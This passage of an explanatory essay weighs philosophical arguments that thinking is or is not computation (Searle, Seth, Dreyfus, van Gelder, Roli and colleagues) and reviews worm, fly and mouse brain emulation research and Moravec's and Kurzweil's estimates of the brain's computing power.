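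AI's record so far doesn't seem to show a fixed limit. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems set for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics have better evidence in the amount of data machines need to learn. Large language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child learns to talk from many millions. But machines can be capable even if they learn inefficiently, and consciousness is only one of many differences between children and models that could explain the gap.

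A lack of motivation is also less of an obstacle than it may seem, because AGI, as defined here, requires the ability to do the work, not the desire to do it. Seth distinguishes goals that arise within an organism from goals that someone gives to a machine. A machine without goals of its own might never decide to study mathematics, but it could still prove a theorem if asked.

Klatzmann and Doerig report broad agreement among scientists that current AI is not conscious, although it is rapidly acquiring abilities in language, vision, memory and autonomous action. If the scientists are right, those abilities don't require consciousness. If some current systems are in fact conscious, the third premise is false. Each new ability raises the same difficulty for the argument, though some ability that machines still lack might require consciousness.

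Seth also considers a possible limit that wouldn't depend on consciousness. Some forms of intelligence might rely on properties of living matter that no computer can simulate well enough, though he doesn't name a task that would be out of reach. He thinks an accurate enough simulation can count as real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly about what a system does.

### If Searle and Seth are right

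Even if Searle and Seth are right, predictions of highly capable machines would be unaffected, since neither identifies any intellectual work that computers can't do. Chalmers's emulation argument would also be unaffected, because it concerns intelligence measured by behaviour.

Seth's view of digital computers, if correct, would greatly weaken the case for uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer. Moravec thought that the robot surgeon's patient would still be alive in the machine. If Seth is right, the machine would not be conscious and the patient would have died. His family might not be able to tell, because the machine might still talk like him and remember his childhood.

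There would also be less reason for concern about the welfare of machines. Seth warns that conscious AI could bring new forms of suffering on a huge scale, but if digital computers can't be conscious, they can't suffer. Machines with more lifelike hardware might still be a concern, and he notes a suggestion that frustrating the preferences of an unconscious AI might still be wrong. Whether AI can be conscious is also unsettled. *AI and Consciousness* says it is a mainstream view among leading experts that there is a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term, but lists Seth, Block and Searle among those who think it is far off, if it is possible at all.

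Machines that only seem conscious would still cause problems. Seth compares them to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look different in length even to someone who has measured them. People may be unable to stop feeling that a machine has a mind, even if they believe it doesn't. They may care for the machine and neglect people and animals that can suffer, or they may teach themselves to ignore its apparent feelings and become less sensitive to real ones.

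## Is thinking something other than computation?

Searle and Seth doubt that programs can understand or feel. Other critics deny that intelligence itself is computation, and some conclude that no program will ever match it.

### Dreyfus's four assumptions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first of these critics. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a field that kept having quick successes and then getting stuck. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he traced the field's optimism to four assumptions that he thought nobody had justified.

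The biological assumption was that the brain works with on-off signals, as a digital computer does. Dreyfus replied that whether a signal is digital depends on how the system uses it. Von Neumann had already suggested that the brain uses the rate of impulses, which varies continuously. Few AI researchers still held the biological assumption by 1972.

The psychological assumption was that the mind follows rules for manipulating symbols, even when the person isn't aware of it. Newell and Simon had compared their program's steps with what people said aloud while solving problems. Dreyfus objected that the match was partial, and that they had chosen tasks people can talk through, leaving out others such as recognising a face or understanding a sentence. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of the book, he called the assumption "empirically untenable".

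The epistemological assumption is weaker. On this view, people may not follow rules, but someone could still write rules that reproduce what they do. For example, a cyclist keeps her balance without knowing any physics, but a physicist can write a formula for how she turns the handlebars. Dreyfus accepted that such rules could in principle describe physical processes in the brain. He denied that this would provide a theory of intelligent behaviour, because people have to judge when a rule applies, and a second rule for making that judgement would need a third rule for when to apply it, and so on.

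*Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* describes the ontological assumption as the view that what people know about their world consists of discrete, explicit pieces. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example of a sentence that is hard to translate, which shows the difficulty with this view. A child is looking for his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". A translator has to realise that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could add the sizes of boxes and pens to the program, but the next sentence would depend on some other fact. Dreyfus thought that no list of facts would be long enough, and that a longer list would make it harder to find the relevant ones.

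### Which of his predictions held?

Dreyfus was right to doubt the field's timetable. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. By 1965 one expert was claiming that a program had found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was about the angles of an isosceles triangle and that Pappus had known the proof in about AD 300. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure.

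He was also largely right about programs whose rules people write by hand. Some became useful in narrow fields, but none acquired the common sense that the playpen sentence requires. In 2007 he said that he had won and that his opponents had given up.

But Dreyfus also made a broader prediction. He thought that significant progress in the harder areas, including translation, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing example. The prediction turned out to be wrong. A modern language model runs on digital chips, and it can usually translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly without being given a rule about pens. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts its connections until it predicts text well.

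The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described two schools of AI, one based on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning. The success of the learning school supports Hubert's case against the psychological assumption, since a network can do skilled work without anything like the rules that Newell and Simon looked for. But it weakens his case against the epistemological assumption, because a trained network is itself an exact procedure, which Prony's workers could carry out given enough time. Its billions of numbers are a formal description of how to do the job, even though they are not rules that anyone could have written.

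In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had complained about this gap in the argument. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert was right about the logic, although AI researchers at the time didn't have the algorithm either.

Dreyfus accepted in 1992 that neural networks could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes that expertise depends on. He still thought they lacked what makes things matter to people, such as a body, needs and a culture.

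### The steam-engine governor

People often defended computationalism by asking what else thinking could be. As *What else could it be?* (2010) explains, the philosopher Tim van Gelder answered in 1995 by comparing two solutions to a problem from the age of steam. An engine that drives a cotton mill has to run at a constant speed, but it speeds up when workers disconnect a machine and slows down when the steam pressure falls. Someone has to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls the flow of steam. A computer could do it like this:

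1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1.
4. If not, measure the steam pressure and calculate how much it has to change.
5. Calculate how far to turn the valve to produce that change.
6. Turn the valve, and go back to step 1.

James Watt's eighteenth-century governor does the same job without any of these steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise. The arms are linked to the valve, so as they rise they close it, less steam gets through, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and open the valve.

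Van Gelder described the arms with an equation for how their angle changes:

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle. The first term on the right is the outward swing, the second is the pull of gravity g on an arm of length l, and the third is friction. At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms balance. For arms half a metre long, this angle is about 44 degrees at 50 spindle turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute.

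The equation covers only half of the system, because the angle also affects the speed through the valve. The angle and the speed are always changing each other, so the governor doesn't measure and act in separate steps. Van Gelder concluded that nothing in the governor represents the speed. He thought cognition might also consist of quantities that continuously affect one another, without symbols or steps.

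The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed about representation, arguing in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does stand for the speed, since the valve can respond to the speed only through the angle. A longtime supporter of van Gelder's argument wrote in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel may have been right about part of this. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks critics of computationalism rely too much on intuitions about very simple devices. He suggests comparing cognition to the MONIAC, an analog computer that used flowing water to model an economy. On that comparison, a system could work continuously and still compute.

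Whoever is right about the angle, the governor is a counterexample to one argument for computationalism. The six steps correctly analyze the task, but it would be wrong to infer that the governor follows them. Similarly, a psychologist who can write an algorithm for catching a ball hasn't shown that anyone uses it. The governor example doesn't show that the mind resembles a governor, though. A governor responds only to the engine it is attached to, whereas a person can plan a holiday for next summer or wonder whether a number is prime.

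It also doesn't rule out replacing the governor with a digital computer. A computer can solve van Gelder's equation in small time steps, and engineers now use digital controllers to regulate engines. A car's cruise control measures the speed and adjusts the throttle many times a second, much as in the six steps, which keeps the car at a steady speed on hills.

### Behaviour as interaction

Lyon and Keijzer's *The Human Stain* describes a wider change in cognitive science from the mid-1980s, when researchers began paying more attention to the brain and to the surroundings in which people act. Van Gelder was part of this movement. He and the linguist Robert Port wrote that the cognitive system was the nervous system, body and environment together, not just the brain.

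Some arguments that thinking isn't computation build on the work of the psychologist James Gibson in the 1960s. Gibson thought that the light around a moving animal contains rich information, which the animal can use directly. The usual theory was that the eyes supply poor information, from which the brain has to work out what is there. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a fly ball by running so that it always seems to rise at a steady rate. If it seems to slow down, he runs forwards, and if it seems to speed up, he backs away. He doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed and angle or calculate where it will land.

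Gibson also introduced the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, good or bad. A step affords climbing to someone with long enough legs but not to a baby, so an affordance is a relation between an animal and its surroundings.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has applied similar ideas to the brain. He argued in 1999 that behaviour is a continuous loop, in which an animal acts to change what it will sense next, rather than a sequence from input to output. If the brain first decided what to do and then planned the movement, it should prepare only one movement at a time. Cisek and John Kalaska tested this in 2005 by showing monkeys two possible targets and only later telling them which one to reach for. Before the monkeys were told, cells in a brain area that prepares movements were already active for both directions. Afterwards, the activity for the wrong target died away.

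This is good evidence against a strict order of perceiving, deciding and acting, at least for reaching. It isn't evidence against computation, because a program can also let several options compete, and Cisek has built computer models of the process. The importance of the body doesn't rule out machine intelligence either. Robots have bodies, and much intellectual work, such as checking a proof, involves little interaction with anything except text.

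### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turned Gibson's idea into an argument that no algorithm can have general intelligence. Their main example is an engine block. Its designers meant it to drive a car, but someone could use it as the chassis of a tractor, as a paperweight, as a rack for wine bottles or to crack coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can say how many other uses it has. In outline, they argue:

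1. A general intelligence has to be able to improvise, which means finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the categories built into it and whatever follows from them.
4. So an algorithm can't find a truly new use for anything.
5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut using only the engine block that has been its paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left. They say the robot would have no way to tell which of these discoveries was progress, so it could succeed only by luck. If its programmers had told it that hard, sharp things break brittle ones, it could deduce the answer, but then it wouldn't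 have discovered anything.

The second premise doesn't support the conclusion. Nobody can list every sentence of English either, but a short set of rules can generate any number of sentences that nobody has written. The block's use as a paperweight may not imply its use as a nutcracker, but both uses follow from its weight, shape and hardness. A simulation that recorded only those properties would have no entry for "nutcracker", but a program that dropped the simulated block on a simulated coconut would still find that the shell broke. People who work out how to open a coconut presumably also rely on what they already know about hard and brittle things.

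Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast but fixed number of ways. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can make things that no list of those combinations includes. This is a fair criticism of a program that represents only whole bricks. A more detailed program could represent cut plastic, but Roli and colleagues could reply that it would still leave out some other property of real bricks.

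A physical experiment is a better test. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program that rewired a board of transistors by variation and selection, scoring each circuit on how well it produced a regular oscillation. One successful circuit worked as a radio, using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up a signal from a nearby computer. The program contained nothing about radio waves, and the researchers hadn't planned for them.

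Roli and colleagues respond to cases like this by saying that people still choose the goal, and that whatever a learning system finds was implicit in how people set it up. But if a use that no designer thought of and no code described counts as implicit, it is hard to see what could count as new. An animal's discoveries also depend on the senses, body and brain it started with.

Current language models can suggest unusual uses too. Psychologists measure creativity by asking people for new uses of everyday objects. When Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to chatbots in 2023, the chatbots scored higher than people on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. An AI agent, which is a language model that can run programs and use other software, can also write a substitute when a tool it needs is missing. This evidence is limited because the models learned from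 text that describes many odd uses of things. A harder test would give a robot an unfamiliar object and a problem that nobody has written about.

Roli and colleagues have better evidence from artificial life, where researchers let simple programs reproduce, mutate and compete. In a system called Avida, some of these programs became parasites of others. But such simulations tend to stop producing more complex forms after a while, whereas life on Earth has continued to produce them. This may be because of the limit on new uses, or because the simulations are small and have a short history.

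### Can a machine want anything?

Roli and colleagues think the deeper reason algorithms can't improvise is that nothing matters to them. Whether hardness is relevant depends on wanting the coconut open. They think only a living thing can want something, because it has to keep making and repairing itself to survive. Wanting in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and they attribute it even to bacteria. They argue that an AI system only turns inputs into outputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its own organisation. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops the same contrast.

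A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model does have such a history, in the connections it learned during training. That answers the claim about history, because two models with different training respond differently to the same question. Training doesn't give the model anything to lose, but a goal that someone else supplies may be enough to make things relevant. A chess program can distinguish useful moves from useless ones even though it didn't choose to play chess. Roli and colleagues count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so a program with supplied goals would fall short of their definition however well it worked. AGI in the sense used here doesn't require a system to set its own goals.

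*The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger's essay based on a February 2026 talk, gives a more mathematical reason for thinking that computation can't fully describe life. A cell's proteins need the right chemical conditions to fold, and other folded proteins maintain those conditions. Each process exists only because of the others, so Jaeger argues that nobody can define in advance all the states a cell could enter. Like Landgrebe and Smith, he infers a limit on machines from the lack of a complete model.

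However, a simulation only needs to work out the next state from the present one, as a weather program does. It doesn't need a list of every future state. Jaeger says that the laws of physics and chemistry constrain but don't determine how the parts of a cell relate to one another. If he is right, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis may be false for cells. But he is making a large claim about nature, and the circular organisation of cells doesn't establish it, because molecules in a circle of causes may still obey ordinary laws.

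Even if living things can do something that no algorithm captures, it might not matter much for AGI. Jaeger accepts that simulations can reproduce some of what a cell does, and limits his conclusion to current kinds of computer. Roli and colleagues compare their result with Gödel's theorem and point out that mathematicians rarely meet a relevant statement about numbers that their theory can't handle. If behaviour that no algorithm captures is equally rare, a machine could miss all of it and still do nearly everything people do. Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that their argument has no practical importance if nobody could tell a good enough imitation from the real thing. They answer that their account explains living things better, which is a reason to prefer it in biology but doesn't identify a task at which the imitation would fail.

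### What a model of the brain leaves out

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta argues that scientists have to simplify the brain to study it at all, and that comparing it to a computer is one way of doing so. Her criticism of computational neuroscience doesn't depend on finding something that computers can't do. In a podcast interview introduced by Cooperrider (2026) in *Why the brain is not a computer*, she discusses this comparison and two other ways of simplifying the brain, describing it in mathematics and breaking it into parts.

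Early in her career, Chirimuuta tried to build computational models of cells in the visual system. A standard model of such a cell multiplies the brightness at each point in part of the scene by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model predicts the cell's response to simple striped patterns well, but is much less accurate for natural scenes. Researchers can still learn a lot from it, but Chirimuuta thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the cell is really doing this sum and that everything else about the cell is incidental.

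Computationalists can reply that every science simplifies. Physicists treat planets as points, and nobody doubts that planets have mass. If a computational model keeps predicting what a brain does in new situations, the best explanation may be that the model describes something real. This reply is reasonable, but it has to be justified separately for each model, because a model that works for striped patterns provides little evidence about reasoning.

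If Chirimuuta is right, neuroscientists have useful computational models of the brain, each of which leaves something out, but they haven't discovered that the brain is a computer. People therefore can't cite such a discovery to argue that a machine could think. Chalmers's emulation argument doesn't rely on that discovery, but it does require a simulation that keeps the details intelligence depends on. To find out which details those are, researchers would have to build a simulation of a brain and see what it can do.

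## Has any brain been run on a computer?

No computer simulation has reproduced everything an animal's brain does, but researchers have simulated part of a worm's nervous system and most of the neurons in a fruit fly's brain.

### Scan, translate, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan for copying a brain. First, technicians preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them finely enough to see individual connections. Second, software traces each neuron through the images, finds its synapses and estimates the numbers needed to model it. Third, a computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

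*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour by the same internal causes as the original. This is stricter than Chalmers's use of the word, which concerns only behaviour. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

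"The same internal causes" could mean anything from the roles of whole brain regions to the movements of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions, or brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The impulses of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
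| 5 | Also the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8–10 | Also how proteins fit together, where they are and how single molecules move |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Adding detail to a brain model reduces how much its builders have to understand about what each part does, but it increases the computing power needed, possibly beyond what anyone could supply.

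The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a cut-off below which small details don't affect the larger behaviour. To emulate an old computer, a programmer only has to track its ones and zeros, because small changes in the electrical currents don't affect them. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, so small eddies can change large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a cut-off somewhere above the level of atoms, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if it didn't. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most of the experts thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still say it is unresolved which biological details matter.

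One of Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria is a "species generic" emulation, which would have the full range of human behaviour and learning ability but no particular person's memories. Such an emulation would be enough for Chalmers's argument.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and most of these worms have 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one neuron to another. Forty years later, no one has fully emulated the worm.

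The main reason is that the map shows which neurons connect, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strongly, or how the receiving neuron responds. To measure these properties directly, a researcher has to dissect a worm, hold it still and record from one or a few cells at a time. Such measurements exist for only a few neurons, so modellers have filled the gaps with guesses and with data from other animals.

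Some signals also bypass the wiring. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides. The worm has genes for more than 300 of them, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes any. Individual worms also differ in up to half of their synapses, and nobody knows how much that matters.

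OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. But signals pass only from its neurons to its body, so it can't respond to what it touches. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals also pass back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons at about level 5, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it, much as real worms do.

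The BAAIWorm team checked their models of five neurons against recordings from real cells. They then used a program to search for connection strengths that would reproduce the activity of real worms' neurons. This is a weakness, because many different sets of strengths can produce the same activity, and a set that works for the model's only behaviour so far may fail for the next.

Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

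### The fly

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete map of one female's brain, with more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent a total of about 33 working years correcting it.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a level 4 simulation of about 127,400 neurons built from this map. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Firing raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on which neurotransmitter it probably releases, which other researchers had predicted from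 the microscope images.

Shiu and colleagues took the other electrical properties from earlier work and used the same values for every neuron. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. A motor neuron called MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, and they set the number so that strong activity in the neurons that taste sugar would make MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

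They then tested the model against live flies. In the model, they activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, to see which would make MN9 fire. They also bred flies in which light would activate the same types, and watched whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87 per cent, so it is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. The wiring was also essential. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas with the correct wiring it did so in every simulation.

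Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from what it leaves out. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the neurons that one was suppressing. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also failed to reproduce the role of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. When they switched off a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells themselves had been silenced.

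The model also leaves out gap junctions, learning and hunger, although a real fly that has just eaten responds differently to sugar. It is a good model of what happens in the moments after a fly tastes something or feels a touch on its antennae, but it can't yet be used to predict much about the fly's behavior over longer periods.

### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly that walks to some food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body.

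Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, combined his model of the brain with another group's model of the visual system and a published model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the team used only a handful and set by hand how much each affects speed or turning. The simulated brain influences when the fly turns or grooms, but the leg movements for walking come from separate controllers, which the team adapted slightly from the published body model and which imitate how real flies walk. The simulated visual system also runs, but it has little effect on the fly's behavior, and the team calls its activity "decorative".

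*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that a convincing video proves little. The researchers connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. Signals from the fly's joints went to randomly assigned sensory neurons of the worm, and an artificial neural network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's neurons, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

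One reviewer pointed out that the paper hadn't tested this. Another noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the worm's neurons may have supplied a useful rhythm. The experiment also differs from Eon's, which connected the fly's own command neurons to movements those neurons are known to influence. So it shows only that lifelike walking is no evidence that Eon's simulated brain is accurate, not that the brain is useless. Eon could provide better evidence by shuffling the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checking whether the fly still finds its food.

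### As many neurons as a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. Software found roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses there, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Images of a whole mouse brain at a similar resolution would fill about a million terabytes.

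Simulations can be much larger than the maps. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Other teams have simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, using much simpler models of each neuron. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse or human brain, so the modellers had to generate most of the connections from statistics, such as how often one type of neuron connects to another.

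A simulation can therefore have as many neurons as a brain without doing what the brain does. After IBM announced a "cat-scale" simulation in 2009, a writer in The New Atlantis observed that the researchers could have simplified the neurons further and used the computing power they saved to add more. The same machine would then have run an "ape-scale" or "human-scale" simulation without being any closer to thinking like an ape or a human. Similarly, Shiu and colleagues' shuffled fly brain had the right number of neurons but almost never responded correctly to sugar.

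Large simulations are still useful for finding out what the hardware can handle. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. They also scored existing simulations on ten features, such as the accuracy of the wiring and the ability to learn. None scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every simulation.

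### Does emulation require understanding?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours, and the emulation would then be intelligent.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) provides some support for this, although it addresses a different question. Many neuroscientists believe that a lack of data is the main thing stopping them from working out how the brain processes information. Jonas and Kording tested this belief on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

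In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games. Each transistor is a simple switch that helps with some general operation, such as addition, but a neuroscientist who got this result from part of a brain might conclude that the part was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording could record everything in the chip and still couldn't explain from their results how it worked. *A dynamical perspective* draws a similar lesson for biologists who collect huge amounts of data on genes.

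However, Jonas and Kording studied a simulated chip. Enthusiasts had photographed a real one under a microscope, traced its circuits and written a program that simulated every transistor, and this program could run the games. They had scanned, translated and simulated the chip without having to know how *Donkey Kong* was written.

But the enthusiasts did know how a transistor works, and they knew they could ignore everything about it except whether it was on or off, because engineers had designed it that way. Neuroscientists can't be sure that neurons can be simplified like this. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that some understanding is necessary to decide which data to collect and to test the result. With Usnea, for example, Shiu and colleagues noticed that something was missing only because they already knew what those cells do in live flies.

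### Are human emulations coming "before long"?

Chalmers's second premise was that people will be able to emulate the human brain within centuries. These results don't refute it. The simulations have mostly failed for lack of measurements, and nobody has found a process in a worm or a fly that a computer can't simulate. Maps are also getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a larger effort might speed up progress.

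The worm's brain map has existed since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the brain, which is a reason not to predict progress in emulation from progress in mapping. Modellers also need to know what the neurons do, and this gets harder to measure as brains get bigger. Researchers can record about half of a worm's neurons at once, but only about 1 per cent of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording from every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would probably have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody can yet do this reliably even for a worm.

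If researchers learned to simulate the brains of worms and flies accurately, Chalmers's premise would be much more plausible. If they measured everything they could think of in a worm and the simulation still behaved wrongly, that would be some evidence against scale separation. It seems possible but far from certain that scientists will be able to simulate the human brain's cells and connections by 2100, as Chalmers estimates. If AGI arrives within ten years, as Sutskever suggested, it will probably come from some other kind of machine.

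## Can the brain's computing power tell us when AGI will arrive?

Someone who doubts that anyone will emulate a brain soon can still use the brain to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computing the brain does, work out when computers will do as much, and expect machines of similar ability at about that time. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, but neurons don't add and multiply numbers the way a chip does, so whoever makes the estimate has to decide which brain events to count and how many operations each is worth.

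### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec knew how much computing robots needed to see, so he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He set out the calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges and movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take:

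1,000,000 patches × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

He counted the jobs the retina does, rather than impulses or synapses. He assumed that it does only two, and that the rest of the brain does as much work for its size. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels and signals when something expected fails to appear. The estimate also depends on scaling by size. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by number of neurons would give 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>.

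Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. By that estimate, machines reached world champion level with about a thirtieth of a brain's power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

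In 1988 Moravec expected machines to match people by about 2010. Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The hardware prediction was fairly good. In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could do about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which matches his estimate for the brain if one instruction is worth about one FLOP. But having the hardware did not provide a program that could think like a person.

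Moravec believed that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware. In an exchange published in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether the field should then give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec maintained that computer power determined the rate of progress under the circumstances of the time.

### Kurzweil's connections

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the number of connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second for every connection. This gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

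Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates lists several others by Kurzweil. In 2005 he got 10<sup>14</sup> by scaling up a model of how people locate sounds, and 10<sup>15</sup> by scaling up a simulation of part of the cerebellum. He gave an upper limit of 10<sup>19</sup> for a simulation that would reproduce someone's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for every impulse that arrives at a synapse to cover interactions between signals in the dendrites. Kurzweil's figures differ by a factor of 100,000, depending on what he wanted the computer to reproduce.

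### Carlsmith's four methods

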